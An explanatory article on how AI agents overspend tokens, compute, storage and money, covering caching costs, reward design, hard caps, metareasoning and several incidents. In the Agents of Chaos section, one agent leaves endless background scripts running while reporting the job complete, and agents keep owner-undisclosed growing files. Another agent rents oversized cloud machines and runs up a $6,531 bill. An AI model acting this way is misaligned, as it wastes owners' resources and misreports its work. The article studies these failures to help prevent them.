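# Teaching AI Agents to Respect Their Own Computing and Storage Budgets

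## What an agent spends when it carries out an instruction

An AI agent is a language model that acts in repeated steps through tools, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a web browser or an email account. Someone gives it an instruction, and it works until it writes a final answer or something stops it, which may take seconds or weeks. It consumes tokens, which are the units of text that a model reads and writes and that most providers bill for, as well as processor time, memory, disk space and, fairly often, money. The agent's owner is the person or organisation that runs it and pays for these resources. Anyone else who writes to it is a non-owner.

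A budget is a stated limit on one of these resources for one task or one period. Agents do not reliably keep to budgets, and a few have run indefinitely or filled the systems they depend on. To do better, an agent must be able to stay within a limit and judge whether a request is worth the resources it would use. Both abilities require some record of what the agent uses and when.

### The agent loop

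Most agents run on much the same cycle. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other computer work. A program around the model, called the harness, first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the entire longer prompt back to the model. Each such pass is a turn, and the turns continue until the model writes a message with no tool call.

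That last rule is the loop's termination condition, which determines when the loop must end, and it depends entirely on what the model writes. Nothing in the basic loop adds up the cost so far. Bolin remarks that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it answers, but the concern there is that the conversation could outgrow the context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at one step), rather than the owner's bill.

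### What each turn uses up

Every turn uses tokens, both when the model reads the prompt and when it writes its reasoning and next tool call. Tool calls are also worth counting, because some outside services charge for each request or limit how many they accept. A running tool uses the resources of whatever machine it runs on, and the number of tokens is a poor guide to how much it uses.

An agent can take a long time to carry out an instruction while leaving its owner's machine nearly idle, because it may spend much of that time waiting for a response from elsewhere. In *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) timed agents on seven benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. When the agent answered questions from a local store of documents, searching that store took 62% of the time. In web research, waiting for websites and search services took the largest share, 49%.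 In programming, the agent mostly waited for the model, though shell commands took 39% of the time.

The load on that machine comes in bursts. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded 144 runs of a coding agent, each inside a container, a sealed-off environment with its own files and processes. The agent's software used a steady 185 megabytes or so of memory. Running tests or installing packages raised this to between 500 megabytes and 2 gigabytes, usually for a second or two. In one task on a medical-imaging library, memory use averaged 264 megabytes and peaked at 4,060. Memory use depended on the command rather than the tool. The same shell needs almost no memory to check the state of a folder but can need gigabytes to run a test suite. The container images (the stored files from which each environment starts) also took up disk space. They averaged 3.5 gigabytes, and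 those for 111 tasks came to 456 gigabytes.

*PeakBench* (2026) turns this sort of measurement into a profile for each tool. Its protocol runs a tool on three different inputs and records its processor, memory and graphics processor use, along with its network and disk traffic. The profile describes a call only while it runs, but a call can leave behind files and processes that continue to use resources. A file occupies disk space until someone deletes it, and a background process can keep working after the agent has reported the job done. A forgotten process can therefore cost money every hour after the run has ended and the token bill has stopped growing.

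### Internal and external budgets

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts what an agent spends by where the spending arises. An internal budget limits the agent's own computation, which in practice means the total number of fresh tokens it generates across all its turns. An external budget limits the money, time and storage that the agent's actions use up. It usually sets a separate limit for each of several resources, and the agent has to stay within all of them at once.

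One example of an external budget is a simulated warehouse that an agent manages for 24 weeks. The agent has limits on dollars spent, weeks, and "item-weeks" of shelf space. These limits can conflict. Buying more stock gives the agent more to sell but fills the shelves, and borrowing provides cash now but requires repayments later.

An agent can use a lot of one budget and almost none of the other. A command that fills a disk or an order that empties an account can take only a dozen tokens, while an agent may reason for a hundred thousand tokens and change nothing outside itself. Tool calls and money fall under both budgets. A tool call uses tokens when the agent writes it and when the result comes back, and it also sets off whatever the tool does. Money can be spent through the agent's actions, but it also pays for the tokens. The distinction is useful mainly because a limit on one budget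 gives no protection on the other.

### Why long runs cost so much

The internal budget defined above counts only fresh tokens, but the bill also includes the entire history, which the harness sends back to the model at every turn.

Suppose each turn adds 2,000 tokens, counting both what the model writes and what the tools return. After 100 turns, the agent has produced or received 200,000 new tokens. But the model reads all the accumulated tokens at every turn, so it reads 2,000 at turn 1, 4,000 at turn 2, and 200,000 at turn 100. In total it reads 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 2,000 × 5,050, or about 10.1 million tokens, which is about 50 times the number of new tokens. In general, a run of *n* turns that each add *k* tokens requires the model to read *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens, so doubling the number of turns nearly quadruples the tokens read.

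Providers reduce this cost with caching. The provider stores the computation it has done on the start of a prompt, and when the next prompt begins with exactly the same text, it reuses that work and charges less. Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a guide and price list, gives the price of a million input tokens for the model Claude Opus 5.5 as $4 at the ordinary rate, $5 when the system also writes them to the cache, and $0.20 when it reads them back. The table applies those prices to the example, treating all tokens as input for simplicity.

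| Turns | New tokens | Tokens read in total | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20,000 | 110,000 | $0.44 | $0.12 |
| 50 | 100,000 | 2.55 million | $10.20 | $0.99 |
| 100 | 200,000 | 10.1 million | $40.40 | $2.98 |
| 200 | 400,000 | 40.2 million | $160.80 | $9.96 |

Tokens that the model writes cost extra, at $20 per million. If they make up a quarter of the new material, they add a dollar to the 100-turn run. Rereading is still the largest part of the bill at $1.98, even though reread tokens are billed at a twentieth of the normal price.

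Bolin notes that with cache hits, the work of running the model grows in proportion to the conversation's length instead of its square. Part of the bill still grows with the square, because the provider charges a little for every token it reads from the cache and the number of those tokens grows that way. The discount is also easy to lose. By default, Anthropic keeps a cache entry for five minutes after its last use. If a test suite takes six minutes at turn 100 of the example, the next request has to write all 200,000 tokens to the cache again, for about $1.00 instead of five cents. Changing anything early in the prompt has the same effect. Codex, for example, once kept missing the cache because a bug made it list its tools in an inconsistent order.

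Measurements of real agents fit the arithmetic. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 real software problems. On average, a problem took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code and 3,500 times as many as a single-question coding exercise. When they looked more closely at one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cache reads used the most tokens and cost the most money in every phase of the work. The models are about a year old and prices have since fallen, but the loop that produces this pattern is the same.

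When the same model attempted the same problem four times, the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and thirty times as much in extreme cases. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. The expensive runs contained many more repeated views and edits of the same file, so part of the extra money went on text the agent had already read. Bai and colleagues also found that models generally used more tokens on problems none of them could solve than on problems all of them could solve, which is roughly the opposite of what an owner would want.

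### How much owners now spend

The heaviest documented use is inside the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the median member of the company's research organisation was using more than $600 of coding-agent work a day, and the member at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. In January the median researcher had used such agents only modestly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in its *Data Insights* in October that this spending had recently been doubling about every month.

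These sums are at API prices, which an outside customer would pay, and OpenAI's own cost may be quite different. The company is also not a typical owner, because it places no limit on how much its staff may use, as Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Shift to Agentic AI*. Much of the total comes from running several agents at once. This practice has spread, and more than 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. A single agent can also be expensive. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) mentions one test task on which an AI worked for 19 days without human intervention, at a cost of $2,600.

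### Why rewarding success puts no price on resources

Wasteful agents are partly a result of how developers train them. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and each attempt, from the request to the final answer, is called a trajectory. A checking program gives every trajectory a numerical reward, which might be 1 if the finished code passes its tests and 0 if it fails. Training then adjusts the model's policy, which maps what the agent has read so far to the probability of each possible next action, so that the actions in high-scoring trajectories become more likely. No programmer writes the policy directly, so the agent learns whatever behaviour the rewards favour.

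A common family of training methods scores each attempt against the average of a group. Say the model makes eight attempts at one task and four succeed. The average reward is 0.5, so each success counts as +0.5 and each failure as −0.5. If one success took 20,000 tokens and another took two million, both still count as +0.5, and training reinforces the habits behind them equally. If checking everything three times raises the chance of success from 90% to 91%, the reward even favours the checking, however much computing it uses, because the score doesn't include resource use. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) makes the same point about single tool calls, noting that needless ones "incur no penalty as long as the final answer remains correct".

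There is some evidence that this happens in practice. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) gave models optional tools on mathematics problems that they could mostly solve unaided, and counted an average of 0.93 needless tool calls per problem. When the reward depended only on the final answer, the number of turns with tool calls rose by 65% over the course of training. Rewarding efficiency alongside correctness cut those turns by about two thirds in a smaller model and 61% in a larger one, with no loss of accuracy. Mathematics problems are short compared with the work of a deployed agent, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over, but the comparison links the behaviour to the reward.

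Training can discourage long runs even when the reward doesn't include a price. Some training methods discount later rewards, so each extra turn slightly lowers the agent's return, and a run that overflows its context window may fail for that reason alone. Neither effect depends on what the owner pays. Developers can account for the owner's costs by making the reward fall when a run overspends.

### Hard caps and learned restraint

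The simplest remedy is a hard cap, which leaves the model unchanged and uses outside software to stop the run when the agent reaches a set limit. It works on any agent, and the agent cannot bypass it if the software meters the right quantity. Learned restraint is a property of the policy itself. The agent plans its work to fit the budget and finishes, or gives up, before anything cuts it off. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) measures this restraint as natural compliance, the share of runs that end within budget when no cap is in force.

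A cap guarantees only that an agent stays within the limit. An agent that hits a token cap halfway through rewriting a program has used its entire budget and may leave the owner's files worse than before. It is also hard to choose the level of a cap, for example when coding agents use memory in short bursts. Zheng and colleagues calculate that a memory cap set at a task's peak leaves over 90% of the allowance unused, because the peak is so brief. A cap set at the average kills the process during the first large test run, and the agent loses everything it had worked out so far.

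Caps on tool calls during training also teach agents little or no restraint. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) reports that developers of tool-using models have usually controlled excessive calls by setting a maximum number per attempt. Under a maximum of ten, the first ten calls carry no penalty and the eleventh is impossible, so the agent has little reason to stop at three. A strong penalty on every call, by contrast, can discourage the model from trying tools at all early in training, leaving an agent that avoids them even where they would help.

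Training an agent to limit its resource use does not guarantee that it will, because a learned policy only makes some actions more likely than others. An owner who cannot tolerate an overrun still needs a cap, and would like an agent that rarely reaches it. The cap covers only the resources that someone thought to meter. For example, a token limit will end the conversation on time but will not stop a background process, started forty turns earlier, from writing to the disk.

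## How deployed agents exhaust their own resources

An agent can exhaust its owner's resources in at least six ways, which the table lists. One is a forgotten background process, and another involves sub-agents, which are other agents that it starts to do part of its work.

| Mechanism | How it happens | What it mainly uses up |
|---|---|---|
| Task without a termination condition | The instruction starts some work but gives no rule for when it ends | Tokens |
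| Background process left running | The agent starts a script or scheduled job and finishes its own run without stopping it | Processor time and disk space |
| Oversized infrastructure | The agent rents far more computing than the job needs | Money |
| Unlimited retries | An action fails and the agent tries again, however many times it has failed already | Tokens and fees for outside services |
| Unchecked spawning of sub-agents | Agents pass work to new agents, which can do the same | Tokens, multiplied by the number of agents |
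| Records that only grow | The agent keeps adding to a file and never removes anything | Disk space, and tokens if the agent rereads the file |

### The Agents of Chaos experiment

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes several of these failures in detail. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers talked to six agents and tried to make them misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to chat, email, a memory made of text files, and a scheduler. Each agent could run any shell command on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer on a cloud company's hardware), which had 20 gigabytes of storage and ran day and night. Four agents, including Ash and Flux, used Kimi K2.5, and the other two, Doug and Mira, used Claude Opus 4.6. Both models have since been replaced by newer ones.

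OpenClaw can also start an agent when nobody has sent it a message. By default, a "heartbeat" prompts the agent to work through a checklist every 30 minutes, and a cron job (a scheduled task) can start a run at any hour. An agent can therefore use tokens while its owner is asleep.

The researchers did not follow OpenClaw's security advice to keep untrusted people out of an agent's chat channels, and they set out to find failures rather than count them. Their results show that these failures can happen, but not how often they would happen in a well-run deployment.

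In one early failure, which involved no attacker, an agent told to check email and respond when appropriate kept answering messages it had already answered, because the instruction had no termination condition. The researchers first told the agent to devise its own method of tracking its replies, and eventually restricted it to unread emails. Getting this right took several days of revisions. Limiting the length of each run would not have helped much, since each new run could answer the same old email again.

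### Four attempts to start a loop

The paper's fourth case study, on looping, began with a false alarm. A user had been prompting two agents every few messages, but the agents seemed to be replying to each other without end, and their owner panicked and took one of them down. The researchers then tried four times to produce a real loop, each time with a non-owner giving the instructions.

In the first attempt, the researcher asked Ash to look for recently modified files and keep checking until nothing had changed. Ash found one such file and kept checking for about three minutes, at increasing intervals. It then reported that the files were stable and stopped, because the request's stopping condition had been met.

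In the second attempt, the researcher tried to trap Ash in a loop by asking it to write the time of its last check into a file and monitor that same file for staleness, so that checking the file would also change it. Ash wrote two shell scripts instead of looping itself, one to update the file and one to monitor it, left both running in the background, and announced "Setup Complete!" Neither script had a termination condition. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files instead of one, Ash warned of wasted resources, scripts competing for the same files, and processes that would be hard to manage or kill later. It left the two existing scripts running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

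Next, the researcher asked Ash to contact Flux on the chat service Discord and discuss their recent projects. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code publicly to compare itself with the supposed copy. Ash correctly identified the mistake but did not intervene. After about six minutes, Flux resolved the confusion and ended the conversation.

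The last attempt came closest to a true loop. The researcher told Ash and Flux to answer every message from each other with their thoughts and a follow-up question, so the exchange had no natural end. Without being asked, the agents turned it into a joint project and designed a protocol for coordinating agents. Flux also scheduled a job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

The length of this exchange is uncertain. In the February version of their paper, Shapira and colleagues reported that it lasted at least nine days, used about 60,000 tokens, and ended with the owner stepping in. An updated version instead gives a length of about one hour, on 8 February, and no token count. In that version, the agents themselves stopped the scheduled jobs that kept the exchange going.

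Both versions describe an inexpensive failure. At Claude Opus 5.5's output price, 60,000 tokens cost $1.20, and the total would still be small if rereading the conversation multiplied it several times. The problem is that the instruction included no stopping point, so the cost depended entirely on how long the agents happened to continue.

The correction also makes the two scripts the most important attempt, because only they showed no sign of ending. The file check, the identity confusion and the relay of messages all ended without human help. A plausible reason is that every turn in a conversation passes through the model, giving it another chance to write something that ends the exchange, whereas a shell script runs without the model. Once Ash had started the scripts and reported success, nothing in the task would lead it to look at them again. The file check ended by itself after three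 minutes, so it does not fit Shapira and colleagues' conclusion that all four attempts used a disproportionate amount of computing.

Ash's answer about the ten files is harder to interpret. Ash could describe the waste accurately when asked, so ignorance of the danger doesn't explain why it left the scripts running. But the researcher had asked it to monitor a file, monitoring usually has no fixed end, and nobody told Ash to stop. A human assistant might have set up something similar, but would probably have asked how long it should run and told the owner about it. Whether Ash should have accepted the job from a non-owner is a separate question.

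### A growing file and a full mailbox

In the fifth case study, a researcher who was not their owner separately asked Doug and Mira to remember all of their conversations with her. Each agent created a file and added every later exchange to it. The agents' owner watched the server's storage use rise with each addition. The files had no size limit, and neither agent told the owner about them.

The researcher then sent more than ten emails in a row, each with an attachment of about 10 megabytes. After the tenth, the owner confirmed that the mail server was in denial of service, meaning it could no longer serve its users. The researcher stopped the test there because email was her only channel to the agents.

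The agents were responsible for the growing files, but the sender filled the mailbox. The sender's ten large emails would presumably have disabled the server even with no agent connected to it. The emails totaled only about 100 megabytes, or half a percent of each agent's 20 gigabytes. Unless the disk was already nearly full, the mail server must have hit a smaller limit.

The memory files would have taken far longer to cause an outage. If each exchange adds 10 kilobytes of text, it takes two million exchanges to fill 20 gigabytes. If the agent rereads the whole file, token use becomes a problem much sooner, since a hundred exchanges come to 250,000 tokens at roughly four characters per token. The more serious problem is that the agents had no rule for deleting anything, so the file could only grow.

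### Whether the agents lack a self-model

Shapira and colleagues trace both cases to the agents' lack of a self-model, meaning that the agents cannot reliably recognise when a task exceeds their competence or when they should defer to their owner. They use Reuth Mirsky's scale of autonomy, which runs from level 0 (none) to level 5 (full). An agent at level 2 can carry out well-defined parts of a task. At level 3 it can also notice when a situation is beyond it and hand control to a human. They judge that the OpenClaw agents took actions suited to level 4 with the understanding of level 2.

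This diagnosis fits an agent that starts two endless scripts and reports that the job is complete, but parts of it go further than the evidence. The paper concludes from the storage case that an agent will keep allocating memory indefinitely, although the test ended soon after the tenth email. Ash's list of problems also shows at least some understanding of what its scripts could do to the server.

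A simpler explanation for part of the evidence is that the agents weren't automatically shown their resource use. OpenClaw adds files describing the agent's persona, instructions, tools and user to the prompt at every turn. But the agent has to run a command to check remaining disk space or running processes, and it may never do so unless its instructions or a checklist include that step. An owner could supply this information without changing the model. If the agents still ignored it, fixing the problem would require training.

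Sometimes the agents also had no way to stop. In another of the case studies, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but then replied to the next person who wrote. It could not filter incoming messages or halt its own processing. Shapira and colleagues write that even a perfectly calibrated agent would fail in that position.

### A network scan that cost $6,531

The laboratory failures cost very little. Agents that can rent cloud computers can do far more damage in the same time, and one did in May 2026 on DN42, a network where hobbyists practise the technology behind the internet's backbone. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) is a first-hand account from the network's side.

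On 9 May the agent posted a request on the site that holds the registry of DN42, a network its owner wanted it to join and index. It asked an administrator to register it and mentioned a deadline the following week, when its access key for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, would expire. Members told it to read the registration guide and to ask its owner for permission to write code. It later submitted its own registration and set up machines on AWS.

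An AI agent was indexing DN42, a hobby network, which required a port scan to test which services respond at each address. Lan Tian writes that such scans are relatively common on DN42. People who run them usually announce them in advance, let others opt out and keep the rate of requests reasonable. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* that a server rented for $5 to $10 a month could have done the work. The agent rented five machines, each with 48 virtual processors and 192 gigabytes of memory. Its owner shut the agent down after about 24 hours, received a bill for $6,531.30 and asked the community for donations. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

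The size of the machines probably explains only a small part of that bill, since machines like these rent for two or three dollars an hour and five of them cost a few hundred dollars a day. DN42's members may have caused some of the rest, because they had become suspicious of the agent and deliberately wasted its resources. Lan Tian describes them increasing its outgoing data traffic, which AWS charges for, and trying to lead it into a tarpit, a website that feeds junk text to AI systems. They also had it build a website about the people in their chat channel.

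Members also got the agent to work out how long it would take to scan various blocks of addresses. One block, written fd00::/8, contains 2¹²⁰ addresses, so a complete scan at a billion addresses a second would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ years. No amount of hardware can finish that scan. The resources an index needs therefore depend on which small part of the network the agent chooses to scan, and the owner's request, as the agent passed it on, did not specify one.

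InfoQ (2026) traces the incident to a single access key that let the agent rent anything, with no spending limit, and adds that budget alerts trigger only once charges reach the invoice. That explains why nothing stopped the agent, but not why it chose such large machines. The way the owner framed the task may have led to that choice. The agent's opening message mentions a deadline but no budget, which would give an agent some reason to pay for speed.

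### Fifteen thousand calls over one bad record

Outsiders prompted the looping and storage failures in the laboratory and helped to run up the DN42 bill, but a case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security company Mandiant, is evidence that agents can also exhaust their resources among friendly users. Pogorelec (2026), in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, covered the report for the trade press, and Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, describes the sequence of events.

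A financial company assigned an agent to resolve anomalies in its accounts, with permission to read and change its billing databases. The agent found a corrupted null value, a damaged entry where the database should have recorded that there was no data. It called a formatting tool to handle the entry, but the tool failed, and the agent tried one correction after another. In under an hour, with no attacker involved, it made more than 15,000 calls to paid services, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live transactions.

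These figures work out to more than four calls a second at about $3.30 each. An agent that waits for each answer before reasoning about its next step would struggle to keep up that rate, so many of the calls probably ran in parallel. At the same model's ordinary input price, $3.30 would pay for a prompt of over 800,000 tokens, so either the calls carried a very long history or they went to a service that charges much more than a language model usually does. The number of attempts was only part of the problem, and a limit on retries would have needed a spending limit as well.

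Software engineers test programs by feeding them damaged data and making their tools fail on purpose, and a test of that sort might well have exposed the loop. Churchill argues that adversarial testing could not have caught this failure because there was nothing adversarial to catch, which is true of tests that imitate an attacker. Churchill proposes that the agent stop and pass the record to a human when it meets an error it cannot resolve, backed by a hard cap that software checks before each paid call.

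### How common endless loops are in agent code

The press only reports incidents when they are expensive, so its coverage is a poor guide to how common the underlying mistakes are. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the code of 6,549 open-source agent projects for one such mistake, which they call an infinite agentic loop. This is a path through the program that can repeatedly trigger model calls, tool calls or other agents with no effective limit.

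All agents loop, so the definition depends on what counts as an effective limit. In one of the paper's examples, a program keeps calling the model as long as the model's replies request a web search, and adds each request to the conversation. Like the basic agent loop, it ends only when the model stops making requests. Hou and colleagues do not accept that as a limit, but a fixed maximum number of turns would count.

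Their tool, IAL-Scan, examines the code without running it. It first translates each project into a common list of facts, such as where the program calls a model, repeats a step, adds to a record or sets a limit. This step is necessary because much of an agent's looping happens inside its framework and never appears as a loop in the developer's own code. The tool then connects these facts into a graph and looks for cycles that an agent can enter and that contain a costly or growing operation. Finally, it checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. For example, a maximum number of turns for an inner agent does not limit an outer loop that keeps restarting that agent.

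The search covered 33.4 million lines of Python and produced 340 candidates in 264 projects. A language model, GPT-5.5, then discarded the likely false alarms, which left 74. Two researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 68 loops in 47 projects.

| Pattern | Confirmed loops | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retrying after an error, with no limit | 17 | 10 |
| Calling tools repeatedly, with no limit | 16 | 11 |
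| Conversation between agents, with no limit on turns | 14 | 13 |
| Cycle in a planned workflow, with no effective limit | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that set the agent going again, with no limit | 7 | 2 |
| Agents that start, delegate to or evaluate other agents | 5 | 4 |

Retries are the largest group. One project, LiteRAG, requests a plan from a model and repeats the request whenever it cannot read the answer or rejects the plan. It has no limit on attempts, no timeout and no token budget, so charges will keep accruing as long as the model produces malformed plans. An assistant that NVIDIA published as a developer template has a similar fault. When the model returns an empty answer, the program adds a message requesting a real one and tries again, so every failure also makes the next prompt longer. Of the 68 loops, 65 could run up unlimited charges for model calls, and 19 could overflow the context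 window.

Most of the popular frameworks let developers limit turns or iterations. But Hou and colleagues found that developers leave these limits out, disable them, or attach them to the wrong part of the program.

The 47 projects are about 0.7% of those in the search, which is lower than one might expect from the incidents. The figure counts projects that could loop forever, though many may never have done so, and it leaves out any loops the tool missed. It also covers only open-source Python projects, so a company's private accounting agent could be more or less likely to have this flaw.

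The search found little sign of agents multiplying without control. Only five loops involved agents that start, delegate to or evaluate other agents, and none of the incidents described above involved such agents. Caution is still warranted because the number of agents can grow quickly. If every agent starts three others and this continues for five levels, one request results in 364 agents, and limiting each agent's turns does not limit how many agents are started.

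Hou and colleagues also exclude agents that repeat themselves without making progress when the fault is visible only in the agent's behavior and not in its code. Similarly, their method would have missed the two scripts on Ash's server because the scripts did not exist until the agent wrote them.

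## When another step of thinking is worth its cost

A fixed limit on attempts will end any loop, but someone has to choose it before the work starts, and the right place to stop depends on how the work is going. To decide for itself, an agent would have to compare the resources each further step would use with what that step could gain. Deciding what to think about and when to stop is called metareasoning. The theory is much older than language models and comes mostly from statistics, economics and game-playing programs.

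### Counting the cost of thought

In standard decision theory, a rational person picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The theory ignores the time and effort needed to work this out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the statistician I. J. Good observed in 1952 that real agents have an interest in keeping both down. Leonard Savage, another founder of the field, gave an example in 1967. A person who has to bet on a remote digit of π would need to calculate that digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. Savage suspected, but could not prove, that changing the theory to account for the time and effort of thinking would lead to paradox.

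*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the practical idea to two proposals from 1968. James Matheson treated computation as a way of gaining information, so that an analyst could weigh its cost against the expected improvement in the decision. I. J. Good suggested controlling the search of chess programs in the same way, and later used the term "Type II rationality" for agents that choose their computations optimally before they act. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out a general theory in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991).

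### The value of one computation

A computation, in this theory, is a step that changes what the agent believes but not the world, such as simulating a move or reading a document. Let *b* stand for the agent's present beliefs and *U*(*b*) for the expected value of whichever option looks best under them. A computation *c* leads to new beliefs *b*′. The agent cannot know these in advance, but it can average over the possibilities, which is what the E below stands for. If the agent is going to act straight afterwards, the value of the computation is

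VOC(*c*, *b*) = E[*U*(*b*′)] − *U*(*b*) − cost(*c*)

The agent performs the computation with the highest value, and stops when no computation has a value above zero.

Suppose option A is worth 10, and option B is equally likely to be worth 0 or 16. B is worth 8 on average, so an agent that thinks no further picks A and gets 10. If the agent can check B's value first, half the time it finds 16 and takes B, and half the time it finds 0 and takes A, for an average of 13. The check adds 3 on average, so it is worth making if the resources it uses are worth less than 3.

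The check helps only when it changes the agent's choice. If A were worth 16 or more, the agent would keep A whatever it found, so the check would be worth nothing even though B would be just as uncertain. The check would be worth most, 4, if A were worth 8, because the two options would then look equally good. Accuracy matters for the same reason. A check that is right 75% of the time is worth 1. One that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing, because even a favourable result raises B's average only to 9.6, and the agent still picks A. Likewise, a coding agent gains nothing by rereading a file unless something in it could change what the agent does next.

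Thinking often improves an answer gradually. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) models an answer whose value after *t* seconds is 1 − e^(−*kt*), which rises quickly at first and then levels off towards 1, while each second of thinking costs a fixed amount *c*. The agent should stop when another moment of thinking would add only as much value as it costs, which happens at *t* = ln(*k*/*c*)/*k*. With *k* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.04, the agent should think for 9.16 seconds, for a net value of 0.23. If *c* doubles, the best time falls to 2.23 seconds and the net value to 0.02. If *c* is 0.1 or more, the agent shouldn't think at all.

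Similar arithmetic can limit retries, such as those of the accounting agent that made 15,000 paid calls over one damaged entry, even though a retry is an action in the world and not just a computation. Suppose the agent starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *n* failures, its estimated chance of success on the next attempt is 1/(*n* + 2). If repairing the entry is worth $100 and each attempt costs $3.30, about the average in that incident, another attempt is worth making as long as 100/(*n* + 2) is more than 3.30. The agent should therefore give up after 29 failures, having spent about $96. This works only if the agent lowers its estimate after each failure, since otherwise it would judge the 15,000th attempt as likely to succeed as the first.

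### Thinking as a series of decisions

The formula above treats each computation as the last one before the agent acts, but a computation may be useful mainly for what it lets the agent work out next. To account for this, Hay and colleagues describe thinking as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of sequential decisions. They call it a metalevel process because its actions are computations, while actions in the world belong to the object level.

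| Part of the model | Ordinary decision process | Metalevel decision process |
|---|---|---|
| State | The situation in the world | The agent's beliefs, given all results so far |
| Actions | Things the agent can do | Computations, plus one action that means "stop and act" |
| Transitions | How the world responds | How each possible result changes the beliefs |
| Rewards | Whatever the actions earn | A cost for every computation and, on stopping, the expected value of the best option |

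If the agent performs *N* computations at a cost of *c* each and stops with beliefs *b*_N, the best policy maximises the average of *U*(*b*_N) − *cN*. The value of a computation is now the expected improvement from performing it and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of all the computations involved. The stopping rule stays the same.

*Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) gives a more general version that defines the state as the full transcript of computations and results. This suits language-model agents, whose working state is largely a transcript already. The paper also separates search with a penalty for computation from exact search, where a program may stop only once it can certify its answer. An agent told to continue until every test passes is in much the same position as an exact search, because the amount of computation it uses has no influence on when it stops.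 Researchers now apply the version with a penalty to language models, either to decide when a fixed model should stop reasoning, as in *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026), or as a training reward, which Oh and Gobet (2025) describe in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*.

Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the example of A and B, perfect information is worth 3 and each computation costs 0.1, so the agent should average at most 30 computations.

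Individual runs can be much longer. Hay and colleagues consider a choice between an option that succeeds half the time and one whose success rate is equally likely to be a third or two thirds. Each simulation of the uncertain option either succeeds or fails. If each simulation takes little enough computation, the best policy is to keep simulating at least until successes and failures differ by two. Starting from a tie, two simulations lead back to a tie with probability 4/9. (The paper gives 1/3, but the chance of one success and one failure, in either order, is 2 × 1/3 × 2/3.) About one run in 130 is therefore still undecided after 12 simulations. No fixed number of simulations is certain to be enough, so a hard cap will sometimes stop an agent that was right to continue.

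### Why looking one step ahead fails

Using the one-step formula every time is easier than solving the whole process, but it fails when results are useful only in combination. Suppose B's value depends on two hidden bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and B is worth 16 if they differ and 0 if they match. After reading one bit, the agent still has no idea whether the other differs. B is still worth 8 on average, so the agent would still pick A and has gained nothing from the reading. Reading both bits reveals B's value and is worth 3 before subtracting the resources used.

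If each reading reduces the payoff by 1, an agent that looks one step ahead values the first reading at −1, so it stops and takes 10. The table gives the correct values, worked out backwards from the end.

| Beliefs | Value of stopping now | Value of reading another bit | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bit read | 10 | 12 − 1 = 11 | Read |
| One bit read | 10 | 13 − 1 = 12 | Read |
| Both read, bits match | 10 | – | Stop and take A |
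| Both read, bits differ | 16 | – | Stop and take B |

The first reading is really worth 11 − 10 = 1. If each reading instead subtracts 2, the agent should not start, because the two together subtract 4 and add only 3. But an agent that has already read one bit should read the other, since that subtracts only 2 more and adds 3. Finishing a job can therefore be worthwhile even when starting it was a mistake, which is a good reason to estimate the total deduction before starting.

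The example with bits is artificial, but the same problem occurs in practice. The check that is right 60% of the time was worth nothing by itself. Two independent checks of that kind both favour B 26% of the time, and B is then worth about 11.1 on average, so the pair is worth 0.28 before subtracting the computation it uses. Similarly, an agent that is debugging may have to add a logging statement, run the program and read the output, and none of these steps helps without the others.

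Hay and colleagues show that the one-step rule can stop too early but never too late, because whenever it favours another computation, the best policy does too. Their proof assumes that the agent's probabilities are correct. Short-sightedness alone therefore doesn't explain why some agents retry endlessly. Such an agent is more likely to be ignoring the resources each retry uses or overestimating its chance of success.

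The rule can still be useful. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) called its central assumption "untenable in general" but used the rule in a program that plays Othello. The program soundly beat a conventional search program that evaluated positions in the same way, and it examined significantly fewer positions.

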